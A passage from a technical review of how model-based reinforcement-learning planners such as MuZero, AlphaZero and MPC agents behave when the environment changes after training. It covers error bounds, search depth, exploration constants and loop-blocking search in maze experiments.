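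The lemma gives a weak bound when a change is local, because it depends on the largest error anywhere. When the bridge closes, the model gives probability 1 to a state the car can no longer reach, so ε_T is 2, and even the tighter bound allows an error of 19 out of 20. Yet the model still perfectly predicts every route that avoids the bridge. A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* fits the agent's situation better. Its two terms cover the learned model's error and the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the training data. Both are likely to grow after a change, since the old data no longer describe the world and the agent may need a route it seldom took in training.

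### How search selects the model's errors

When a planner picks the plan with the highest of many predicted scores, that score tends to be too high. Suppose one plan is worth 0.50 and the model scores it correctly. All the others are worth 0.40, and the model scores them with independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05.

Each poorer plan has a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring above 0.50. With ten of them, the chance that at least one outscores the good plan is 21 per cent. With a hundred it is 90 per cent, and with a thousand it is practically certain. The winner among a thousand would have a predicted value of about 0.56 but an actual value of 0.40, even though the model is right on average and only slightly wrong about a typical plan. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the general tendency of optimisation to concentrate on errors that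 are rare in the model's training data. A test on similar data could easily miss them.

The cross-entropy method repeats this selection in every round, because it samples new candidates near the best of the previous ones. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the planner's current plan in the simulator after each round. On a task that requires moving through a door between two rooms, 56 per cent of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The cost predicted by the model kept falling throughout.

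Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, on average 85 per cent of a predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20 the share had fallen to 44 per cent, so the planner's choices depended mostly on model error.

The model's large error on this task came from its training data. The images showed the agent moving two units per unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model therefore learned to underestimate movement by half, so the search chose actions that were too large. Nothing in the environment had changed, but a robot that received stronger motors after training would have much the same problem. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate of the final plans rose from 39 to 82 per cent.

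When actions were restricted to the range found in the training data, the share of problems that the planner solved and then lost fell from 52 to 37 per cent on the door task. The restriction made no difference to that share on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where the bad plans consisted of ordinary actions in combinations whose results the model predicted wrongly. On the door task, predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance.

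Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost 14 to 68 per cent of the problems they had solved in some round. The other six lost at most 8 per cent. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that the gap between predicted and achieved cost rose from 8.6 to 16.7 as a planner improved its actions by following the model's gradient for up to 90 steps. But *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no sign that a gradient-based planner exploited its model more than planners that only sampled. With a ten-step horizon, every planner overestimated its return by 2.05 to 2.19, which the paper attributes to the way its value estimate was trained. The harm from selection evidently depends on the model and the task as well as on the planner.

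After the environment changes, the outdated model overestimates the value of the route that used to be best. The search is likely to find that route early, without evaluating thousands of candidates.

### Why acting may not correct the model

Sutton's maze experiments showed that an agent learning from its own actions notices a blocked path much more readily than a new shortcut. Control theorists had already studied a more general form of this problem.

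Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, analysed an agent that has a finite set of candidate models, each with a fixed policy attached. At every step, the agent finds the model under which its observations so far are most likely, and acts on that model's policy. They proved that the agent's choice of model settles down. The final model, α*, gives the right transition probabilities for the actions that its own policy φ chooses:

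P_α*(s′ | s, φ(s)) = P_true(s′ | s, φ(s))

α* may be wrong for any other action. Control theorists call this closed-loop identification, because the agent has identified only the combined behaviour of the environment and its own policy.

Suppose a sorting robot can lift parcels by suction or with a gripper. On the old boxes, suction works 60 per cent of the time and the gripper 30 per cent. The warehouse then switches to new boxes, on which suction still works 60 per cent of the time but the gripper works 90 per cent. The robot has a model for each type of box and starts with the model for the old boxes, so it uses suction.

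Both models give a suction lift a 0.6 probability of success. Even after ten thousand suction lifts, the two models fit the new observations equally well, and any earlier data from the old boxes still favour the old model. The robot predicts the results of its own lifts as accurately as possible, yet it drops 40 of every hundred parcels instead of the 10 it would drop with the gripper. Three successful gripper lifts would favour the new model by 27 to 1, but the old model gives the robot no reason to try the gripper.

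If the new boxes had instead reduced suction's success rate to 20 per cent, the robot would have noticed quickly. Two successes in ten attempts would be about 28 times as likely under a model with the correct figure as under the old one.

This asymmetry follows from the equation. The final model correctly predicts the reward the agent gets from the model's own policy. If that policy is also the best one according to the model, the model's best predicted reward cannot exceed the best reward truly possible. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes maximum-likelihood estimation as biased towards models with lower optimal rewards. In the warehouse, the old model predicts a best success rate of 60 per cent, although 90 per cent is achievable.

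In 1974, Petr Mandl gave a condition that rules out this trap, roughly that any two candidate models must make different predictions whatever actions the agent takes. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) notes that even a choice between two slot machines violates this condition, because playing one reveals nothing about the other. *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) identifies the same problem in current planning agents that update their models during deployment, and counters it by making the model optimistic about reaching the goal.

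### Models that predict only reward, value and policy

MuZero's model raises a further difficulty because it learns to predict only rewards, values and good moves. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right values for a given set of policies. The size of that set matters when the environment changes.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested MuZero's learned models on three tasks without random events: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents for each of the first two tasks and 20 for Breakout, saving copies of each network during training. To measure a model's error, they ran the same sequence of actions in the model and in the real environment and compared the total discounted rewards.

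They first tested the models on the agents' own behaviour, using sequences of up to ten steps for the first two tasks and up to five for Breakout. Errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew with length, so the models were not fully value-equivalent even for the policies that had produced their training data.

He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four actions in the other two, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three tasks and at all stages of training. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that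 the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

The final experiment tested how these errors affected planning. It replaced the value network with random simulated play, so that the model had to supply the rewards, and compared the learned model with the true one. Each search was run twice, once with the learned prior policy and once with a uniform prior that favoured no action. With the uniform prior, the learned model supported some useful planning in the pole task, though much less than the true model did, and failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. With the learned prior and enough simulations, planning did better than the prior policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

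Besides saving computation, the prior policy thus kept the search on action sequences the model could predict more accurately, which He and colleagues confirmed in the pole task.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, along with a network that converted its internal states back into images. The simulated states became less accurate the further ahead MuZero simulated, and errors were generally larger for states from early training, which the final agent no longer encountered. Averaging values over a longer simulated path reduced the error considerably in Go, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. Averaging made little difference in Pong, because the errors consistently had the same sign. It would probably help just as little with errors caused by a change in the rules.

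The training objective may also cause some of the inaccuracy. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MuZero's loss, as normally used, does not always recover the correct model and value function, and proposes corrections.

None of these studies changed the environment after training, so any conclusions about a changed world are inferred from their results. The best plan after a change is often one the agent seldom chose before, and the model was least accurate on such plans even before the change. A MuZero-style driving agent facing a closed bridge may therefore misjudge the ring road, even though the ring road has not changed. Its old prior policy also steers the search back towards the bridge. Weakening the prior would let the search explore the ring road, but would also expose it to more of the model's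 errors.

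## What a larger search budget can and cannot repair

More planning is the obvious remedy for a planner with outdated knowledge. Tamassia and Böhmer argue that, given an arbitrarily high budget, AlphaZero's search would eventually account for its network's errors. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* about plain MCTS, which has no network and estimates values from random simulated play. Its convergence proof does not depend on training, so the proof still holds after the environment changes, provided that the model contains the new dynamics.

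More planning can mean looking more steps ahead (depth), simulating more futures before each real action (simulations), or planning afresh more often during an episode (replans). For example, a car that simulates a thousand drives of five steps each has many simulations but little depth. If it does this again at every junction, it replans more often, but its depth is still five steps.

### What the argument takes for granted

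The argument that more search improves planning assumes a correct model. If the environment has changed since training but the model has not, more search only brings the agent closer to the best plan for the old environment.

The search must also keep trying every relevant action, as UCT and PUCT do unless the exploration constant C or an action's prior probability is zero. The cross-entropy method doesn't guarantee this, so it may almost never sample a kind of plan that scored poorly in the early rounds.

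The search may also need far more simulations to converge than the agent has time to run. Pettet and colleagues give the example of ambulance dispatch, where every second of planning adds to the response time.

Finally, the search must not favour states whose values are overestimated. All planners look for high values, so they run many simulations through overrated states and few through underrated ones, which may stay untested. If the model is correct, simulations through an overrated state also test its value, but after a local change its successors are often overrated too, so the error may go undetected. Performance therefore need not improve steadily with more search, and an agent could do worse with 500 simulations than with 50, even if it would be perfect with a billion.

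### What depth buys when the model is right

The car with the updated map, from the earlier example, stands at a junction ten steps from home by the bridge and twenty by the ring road. The barrier is three steps along the bridge route, and the old network still values the spot in front of it at 0.95⁷, as if it were seven steps from home. We assume that the car searches every plan up to H steps deep and that waiting carries no penalty.

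At a search depth of H, a plan that drives up to the barrier and waits there scores 0.95^(H+7). The ring road scores 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, whether the search reaches the destination or stops partway and uses the network's value, which is still correct on that route. At a depth of 10, the barrier plan scores 0.95¹⁷, or 0.42, so the car drives towards the barrier. The two plans tie at a depth of 13, and the ring road scores higher from a depth of 14.

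Extra replanning doesn't help the car that searches to a depth of 10. Once it reaches the barrier, the ring road is 23 steps long, and the car would need a depth of 17 to prefer it, so it stays where it is each time it replans. Extra simulations don't help either, because the search already covers every ten-step plan.

Let e be the largest error of the value estimate in any state. An agent that looks one step ahead may overrate the action it takes by up to γe and underrate the best one by up to γe, so it gives up at most 2γe per choice. Over all future steps, discounted by γ per step, this adds up to a loss of at most 2γe/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy, a standard result that *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates.

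Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, show how to extend this to more steps. Looking H steps ahead is the same as looking one step ahead with a value estimate that has already gone through H − 1 exact backups. Each backup through a correct model multiplies the largest error by at most γ. An agent that replans with H-step lookahead at every step therefore loses at most

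2 γ^H e / (1 − γ)

At the barrier, the old value is 0.70 and the true value is 0.95²³, or 0.31, so e is 0.39. The car can lose at most 1, and the bound falls below that only at a depth of 54. The car needed a depth of 14. The bound covers the worst case, in which errors mislead the agent again at every step.

Deeper search also takes much more computation. With γ = 0.95, halving the bound takes 14 more steps, which multiply the number of leaves in a full tree with four actions by about 268 million. Efroni and colleagues note that tree search generally takes time exponential in depth, although dynamic programming, which stores one value per state, takes time proportional to depth. Dynamic programming is practical for a maze but not for a city with traffic, so practical planners sample only some of the plans, and the bound no longer applies as it stands.

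### What depth costs when the model is wrong too

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) adds the missing errors. Let ε_m be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured as half the ε_T of the simulation lemma, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Let ε_p be the amount by which the plan the search finds falls short of the best H-step plan. The loss is then at most

2 / (1 − γ^H) · [ M(H) + ε_p/2 + γ^H e ]

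M(H) = ε_m · [ R · (γ + 2γ² + … + (H − 1)γ^(H−1)) + V · H γ^H ]

where R is the highest possible reward per step and V the highest possible value. M(H) comes from a simple count. After t simulated steps, the model may have put up to t · ε_m of the probability on the wrong states, so it may misjudge the reward at that step by t · ε_m · R.

The three kinds of extra planning enter this formula in different places. More simulations reduce ε_p and nothing else. More depth shrinks the last term and enlarges M(H). Replanning changes the factor in front. The factor above fits an agent that carries out its whole H-step plan before it plans again. For an agent that replans after every step it becomes 2/(1 − γ), because each new plan relies on the same faulty value estimate. (Replanning also corrects the starting state, a benefit that this worst-case formula does not show.)

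Suppose R and V are both 1, as in a task with a single reward at the goal. Let γ = 0.95, e = 0.5 and ε_m = 0.005, and assume the search is perfect, so ε_p = 0.

| Depth H | Value error, γ^H e | Model error, M(H) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.005 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.062 | 0.449 |
| 10 | 0.299 | 0.194 | 0.493 |
| 20 | 0.179 | 0.538 | 0.717 |

The sum falls until H = 5 and then rises, even though the model's error is only 0.5% per step. For an agent that replans at every step, the factor in front is always 40, so the bound is also lowest at H = 5. For an agent that carries out its whole plan, the bound is lowest at H = 16. With the factor included, both bounds exceed 1, the largest possible loss, so they don't limit the loss here, but they show how the two errors trade off as depth grows.

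The best depth can be the shallowest or the deepest available. If the agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step, V is 20, and keeping the value error at half the range makes e 10. Each extra step of depth then lowers the sum if ε_m is below e(1 − γ)²/γ, about 0.026, and raises it if ε_m is above that. *Look Before Leap* (2025) derives a similar rule from its own bounds, in which looking several steps ahead helps when the error of the value function exceeds the uncertainty of the learned model.

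Under this rule, a car with an updated map and an old network has no model error after the world changes, so searching deeper can only improve its bound. If the map is also old, both the map and the network have errors, and searching deeper only makes the car rely on the map instead of the network.

Like the simulation lemma, this bound depends on the model's largest error anywhere, so it is of little use for judging the effect of a local change. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to the largest cumulative model error around it. A car using this method could plan far ahead in most of the city and only a few steps ahead near the bridge. But the method learns those errors from experience, so the car would have to encounter the barrier before it could shorten its horizon there.

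*HaM-World* (2026) measured how planning depth affects performance when agents use learned models, on four control tasks whose dynamics stayed the same. Its planner normally looks six steps ahead. The paper varied only this depth at test time and found that the best value was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at six, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation. Performance on the fourth task, pole-balancing, was still higher than at six steps.

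### Why a less accurate model favours a shorter horizon

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, attribute the same trade-off to overfitting. They distinguish the task's discount factor, which is used to evaluate the agent's actual performance, from the guidance discount factor, which is a setting of the planner. Lowering the guidance discount factor shortens the effective planning horizon.

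Their argument is based on the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities when the rewards are fixed. With a guidance factor of 0 and no ties, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state could be optimal. As the factor rises, the set of potentially optimal policies never shrinks, and near 1 it includes almost all policies. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, it then includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner that chooses from so many policies using a model built from little data tends to pick one that fits noise in the data, just as a complicated curve can fit the noise in a few measurements.

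Their bound on the loss has two terms. The first is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which disappears when the guidance factor γ equals the true discount factor. The second is the loss from the model's inaccuracy. It is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², grows slowly with the number of candidate policies, and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples per action. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this second term by at least 100, while four times as much data only halves it.

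Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, where the true discount factor was 0.99. For each problem, they built 1,000 models at each of four data sizes, using 5, 10, 20 or 50 short random trajectories per model, and solved every model exactly. In the problem they plot, the loss was U-shaped as a function of the guidance factor. Across the problems, the best guidance factor rose with the amount of data but on average stayed far below 0.99. Since the planning was exact, the number of simulations did not affect this result.

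A second experiment by Jiang and colleagues varied search depth and the number of simulated trajectories separately. The agent planned with UCT and had an accurate model of RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks on a grid. It simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories per decision, with their length capped at different depths. For each number of trajectories, an intermediate depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. Because the model was accurate, the error came from the search tree, which is only a rough sample of the futures the model can produce. Searching deeper with the same number of trajectories spreads them over many more possible futures.

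Jiang and colleagues studied random errors that shrink as data accumulate. An outdated model's errors would not shrink this way, because more data from before the bridge closed would only make the old map more precise. They also found that cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its construction, picked guidance factors nearly as good as the best fixed one for each amount of data. After a change, cross-validation would probably lead the agent to choose a long horizon when it should choose a short one, because the held-back data would also come from the old world and the old model would predict them well.

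### Search can fail even with a good model

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case in which the model and value function have no errors. An agent stands at the start of a chain of states. One of its ten actions moves it forward, and the other nine send it to a dead end it can't leave. The only reward is at the far end of the chain. The planner samples random sequences of n actions, simulates them and picks the one with the highest value.

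Only one sequence in 10ⁿ avoids the dead end, so the chance that m samples include it is

1 − (1 − 1/10ⁿ)^m

Suppose a planner has ten actions to choose from at each step, samples action sequences uniformly at random, and must find the single best sequence. With 1,000 samples, its probability of finding that sequence is 0.63 for a horizon of 3 and about one in ten million for a horizon of 10. The longer horizon hurts here only because the number of samples stays the same, and the planner would need ten billion samples to get back to 0.63. An agent that instead compared the true values of its ten actions one step ahead would choose correctly every time.

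Real planners do not sample uniformly. TD-MPC2, a leading MPC agent, looks three steps ahead, draws some of its candidate plans from a learned policy, and adds a learned value for the state where each plan ends. The policy makes good action sequences much more likely to be sampled while it suits the environment, but it can make them less likely after the environment changes. If an old policy gives each action of a three-step detour a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the chance that 1,000 samples from it include the detour falls from 63 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

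Chang and colleagues then compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, which learns a similar model but uses it only to form its internal representation, and acts directly from its policy. They added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q, removed it from TD-MPC2, and trained all four versions on 17 simulated control tasks. Search improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of the tasks but made MR.Q worse on 16.

Model accuracy does not explain the difference. In a task where a simulated humanoid must walk, with scores up to 1,000, MR.Q predicted a plan's total value more accurately than TD-MPC2, with an average error of 15 compared with 41. Yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 291 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 273.

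Chang and colleagues attribute the failure to overestimation. During training, search chooses the actions that produce the data, but the value function is updated using the action the learned policy would take next. That action is often missing from the data, so the value function has to extrapolate. Some of the resulting estimates are too high, and both the policy and the search favor actions with high estimates. Adding search to MR.Q led to overestimates in nearly every environment. The only task where it improved the score, a four-legged walker called Ant, also had the least overestimation. TD-MPC2's overestimates were high on the five tasks where search harmed it. This evidence is correlational, but the remedy also supports the explanation.

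The remedy is to train ten value functions and use the lowest of their estimates, both in training and when scoring the end of a simulated plan. Chang and colleagues call the resulting agent MRS.Q and tested it on more than 50 tasks. Scores on the Gym tasks are relative to TD3, an older agent without search, and scores on the other tasks are points divided by 1,000.

| Benchmark | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
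|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

With two value functions instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. Scoring plans with the average of the ten value functions, while still training with the minimum, lowered the score by 0.33 and 0.19 on the same benchmarks, so part of the benefit of taking the minimum comes during planning. On the Control Suite, MRS.Q did slightly worse than MR.Q, which does not search.

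The environment never changed in these experiments, and each agent learned while it searched, so the results do not show how a trained agent responds to a closed bridge. However, they show that an accurate model is not enough for search to help, and that the same search procedure can improve one agent and ruin another. Both findings should also apply when the environment changes after training.

Taking the minimum of ten value functions may not help when the environment changes after training. The method relies on the functions disagreeing about situations that were rare in training. But all ten learned on the old streets, so all ten would rate the road to the bridge highly, and their minimum would be nearly as wrong as any one of them. They would disagree more about the seldom-used ring road, so taking the minimum would lower its rating. This pessimism could therefore keep the car on the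 closed route for longer.

### MuZero with more simulations than it trained on

Hamrick and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known study of how much search contributes. They trained MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and simulated robots, and then removed or varied parts of its search.

Most of the benefit of search came from using it during training. On a scale where a network with random weights scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, a version that looked only one step ahead in training scored 46.7 without search at test time. A version trained with full search scored 90.3 under the same test condition. Searching at test time added only the remaining 9.7 points, mainly in Go and a swing-up task called Acrobot.

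Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps during training, without changing the number of simulations. Depth made hardly any difference on most tasks, and two steps were enough for reasonable play even in Sokoban and Go.

In one experiment, trained agents used up to 625 simulations per move, although most had trained with 50 or fewer. With the learned model, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 points lower than at the usual budget. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator prevented this decline, but larger budgets then raised the median score by only about 2 points.

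Another test replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn regardless of the prior policy. Performance collapsed when the value function was the only learned part still in use, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value, but this did substantially worse than following the policy without any search. The value function was evidently unreliable for actions that the policy seldom chose. MCTS had masked this problem because it seldom evaluated those actions, which the agent may need after the environment changes.

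The experiment closest to a changed environment used Minipacman, a small maze game with ghosts. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then played in new ones. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and dropped sharply beyond that. With the true simulator, search helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, and scores fell only at 3,125 simulations. Even with the best search budget, the agents scored far below what they would have achieved by training on the new mazes.

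In the simulator version of this test, the agent has a correct model but outdated estimates. It got worse when the budget rose from 625 to 3,125 simulations, and Hamrick and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the value function and policy. If the argument for more search is right, the agent should eventually recover, and this result doesn't rule out recovery at a far larger budget.

### More simulations at the same depth

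In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how many action sequences an MPC agent needs to score, again in environments that do not change. They started with a small number and raised it until the success rate on a set of development episodes was close enough to the rate with the full budget. Depending on the model and the task, this took between 3.3 and 80 per cent of the full budget. On a reaching task, an agent called INTACT succeeded 100 per cent of the time with 3.3 per cent of the budget and 85 per cent of the time with the full budget.

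A search budget chosen this way is also learned from the old environment. INTACT can work with very little search because its first guess at an action is already good, but that guess may be the first thing to fail when the dynamics change. Li and colleagues did not test this.

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, varied the planning effort at a single decision and left the rest of the episode unchanged. With 4, 8 and 12 rounds of improvement, the agent solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. In one case that went from success to failure, the predicted cost of the chosen plan fell from 19.7 to 10.3. All the differences came from one scene, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

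How the planner uses its simulations can matter as much as how many it has. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) kept the number of samples at 300 in each of 30 rounds, but carried nearly a third of each round's best sequences over to the next and returned the sequence with the lowest predicted cost from any round. Full success rose from 62 to 71 with one model and from 68 to 78 with another. Searching more thoroughly for low predicted cost helped here, so the models' errors cannot have dominated the choice of sequence.

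### Few experiments change the budget and the world together

Most studies of changed environments keep the planner fixed. Mete and colleagues altered the colour, shape, mass and damping of objects and added seven kinds of image distortion, testing most of their models at several strengths of each change. Their standard planner always looked five actions ahead and replanned at most 30 times. Zhang and colleagues created two changes of dynamics for every task and compared agents that all used the same CEM planner. *AdaJEPA* (2026) allowed more replanning steps to show the progress of a model that adapts. A frozen model has the same errors at every replan.

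Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 vary both the search budget and the environment. The clearest example is Tamassia and Böhmer's set of small mazes, where standard AlphaZero's score hardly changed with the budget once the best route had been reversed. Slightly earlier, Pettet and colleagues ran a broader comparison using a correct, updated model and networks trained before the change.

In their experiments, a larger search budget made up for some changes in the environment but not others. In one task, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and gravity is increased after training. At about five times normal gravity, the old policy without search scored 22 out of 2,500. AlphaZero, searching with its old networks, still reached the best possible performance there once it had enough simulations, but it failed to do so at about fifty times normal gravity.

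In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The agent trained on ice where it always moved as intended, then had to cross ice where it sometimes slipped sideways. The scores are averages, and the best possible score is 1.

| Chance of moving as intended | Old policy, no search | AlphaZero, old networks | Plain MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 63% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
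| 43% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 33% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

(Plain MCTS probably did better on the slipperiest ice because the agent never slips backwards. It can pass a hole safely by aiming away from it, and the more it slips, the faster this works.)

AlphaZero and plain MCTS both had the correct model, so the old networks account for most of the gap between them. On every surface, AlphaZero did about as well as an old policy without search. A likely reason is the exploration constant, which Pettet and colleagues set to 50. With four actions and 1,000 simulations, the weight on the prior policy, λ_N, is then about 1.6, which exceeds the full range of values in a task whose only reward is 1. Unless the program rescaled its values, the search would have followed the old policy almost regardless of what it found. Values in the pole task can reach about 100, so with the same constant the search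 can depart from the prior much more easily there.

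## Greedy or broad search when the budget is fixed

In Pettet and colleagues' experiments, a high exploration constant C probably kept the search close to an outdated policy. Tamassia and Böhmer argue for less exploration after the environment changes, even though unreliable old estimates are presumably a reason to try more alternatives. When the budget is small, they set C to zero and let the search follow the old values, although some of those values are wrong.

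### Why a broad search meets the change late

Under PUCT, raising C sends most of the extra visits to moves that were good before the change. UCT avoids this bias, but its trees stay shallow.

Suppose an agent in a grid has four moves and a budget of 64 expansions. If it spreads them evenly, its tree contains all 20 sequences of one or two moves and 44 of the 64 sequences of three moves. The agent can't discover a wall four steps away until it has walked closer. A greedy search tries each of the four moves at a node once before it goes past that node, so each step takes four expansions, and with the same budget it can look 16 steps ahead.

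A broad search also corrects wrong values more slowly. Each bump into the closed door lowers the estimate only slightly, so a search that checks each path once or twice hardly changes any values. A greedy search keeps returning to the path with the highest estimate, where an error does the most damage.

Tamassia and Böhmer tested this by varying C for standard AlphaZero in mazes that had changed since training. Values of 0 and 0.1 worked best with both PUCT and UCT. In a wider set of tasks, Tamassia found that values up to 0.5 did best in most cases. Higher values did badly even on fairly easy tasks, especially with small budgets.

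The size of the exploration bonus explains why. When the agent is fourteen steps from a reward of 1, a move towards the goal is worth 0.95¹⁴, or 0.49, and a move away is worth 0.95¹⁶, or 0.44. If UCT has divided 64 visits evenly between four moves, the bonus for each is C · √(ln 64 / 16), or 0.51 when C is 1. That is about ten times the difference in value between a good move and a bad one, so the visits stay close to uniform, and an agent that plays the most visited move acts almost at random. When C is 0.1, the bonus is 0.05, which is about the same as the difference in value.

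### What a greedy search can miss

A greedy search risks relying on wrong estimates. Tamassia acknowledges that with too small a budget, it may never get beyond the actions that were best in training. Without an exploration bonus, the search drops an action that looks poor at first and returns to it only if the estimates for all the better-looking actions fall below that action's estimate.

Greedy search therefore corrects overestimates better than underestimates. Sutton found the same asymmetry in his mazes, but here it arises inside the search tree. Even if the model already contains a new tunnel, nothing directs the search there while the usual route still works. The experiments that favour greedy search do not test this case, because their obstacles or moved openings always obstructed old routes.

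Some exploration can also help when nothing has changed. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2021), in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, added epsilon-greedy exploration, which occasionally picks an action at random, to an AlphaZero-style engine for chess and crazyhouse, a chess variant. Together with several other changes, this exploration made the engine significantly stronger. So the low values of C that worked in the mazes are not a general rule for AlphaZero.

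### Extra-Deep Planning

Tamassia and Böhmer combine greedy search with two other modifications in an algorithm called Extra-Deep Planning (EDP). After each real move, EDP keeps the relevant part of the previous search tree. It also blocks loops by removing any action that leads back to a state already on the current path from the root. Bumping into a wall is the shortest such loop, because the agent stays where it was.

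Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018) introduced loop blocking in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Asymmetric Trees*. They studied a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward, the other sends it back near the start, and the only reward is at the far end. Ordinary MCTS, which explores each repeated state as if it were new, solved only the shorter chains, and some of those only partly. With loop blocking, MCTS also solved the longer ones. They used random simulated play instead of a learned value network, and their environments did not change.

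*The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) multiplies each action's exploration bonus by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the tree below remains unexplored. It sets this number to zero for a repeated state. This would have no effect in a greedy search, which has no exploration bonus, so EDP deletes the action that leads to the repeated state. The 2020 paper had mentioned deletion as a simpler alternative.

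In a deterministic maze with a single reward at the goal, deleting these actions cannot remove the best plan, because any plan that visits the same cell twice would reach the goal sooner without the steps in between.

One iteration of EDP, as Tamassia sets it out, runs as follows.

1. Starting at the root, the search follows the unblocked actions with the highest values and records every state it passes.
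2. When it reaches a node with an untried action, it runs that action in the simulator and adds the result to the tree.
3. If the resulting state is already on the recorded path, the search blocks the action and backs up a value of zero.
4. Otherwise, the network evaluates the new state, and the search backs up that value in the usual way.

### The closed opening again, with loops blocked

Suppose the agent stands at the right end of a corridor one cell high and eight cells long. In training, the floor had an opening at this end. That opening is now closed, and a new one has appeared at the left end. The old network gives the agent's cell a value of v, the next cell to the left γv, the one after that γ²v, and so on.

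The search first tries all four moves from the agent's cell. Moving down, right or up leads back to the same cell, so the search blocks those moves and only left remains. In the next cell, moving up or down leaves the position unchanged and moving right returns to the start of the path, so again only left remains. Each cell takes four expansions, and the search passes through the new opening after at most 32, even though the old values fall with every step in that direction. With a budget of 64, at least 61 expansions go through the move to the left, so the agent moves left.

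The zeros also help after the agent has moved one cell to the left. If it starts a new tree there, the cell in front of the closed opening is no longer on the path, and its old value attracts the search again. But all four moves from that cell now lead to a bump or back to the root. After five expansions, one for the cell itself and four for its blocked moves, the average return from going there falls to 0.95v/5, or 0.19v. Without loop blocking, the average in the earlier calculation was still 0.29v after 64 bumps.

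Backing up zero is a shortcut. Tamassia notes that copying the value from the state's first appearance on the path would be more principled, but it would complicate the program, and zeros usefully lower the value of places that lead to many loops. However, they also lower the value of a narrow corridor to the goal, because three of every four expansions there return zero.

Zero would also be the wrong value in a task where every step gives a negative reward, because all real paths would have negative values and the blocked loops would raise the average instead of lowering it.

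### The maze experiments

Tamassia and Böhmer tested EDP in mazes on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent starts in the upper left corner and has to reach the lower right one. Two horizontal walls cross the grid, each with one opening on the left or right. The four mazes, LR, RL, LL and RR, are named for the positions of the first and second openings, so LR has the first on the left and the second on the right.

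The agents trained on LR or RL, and only the openings moved after training. The search had a correct simulator of the new maze. The network received only the agent's two coordinates, so its value and move probabilities for a given cell stayed the same wherever the openings were. The agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and no penalty for bumping into a wall.

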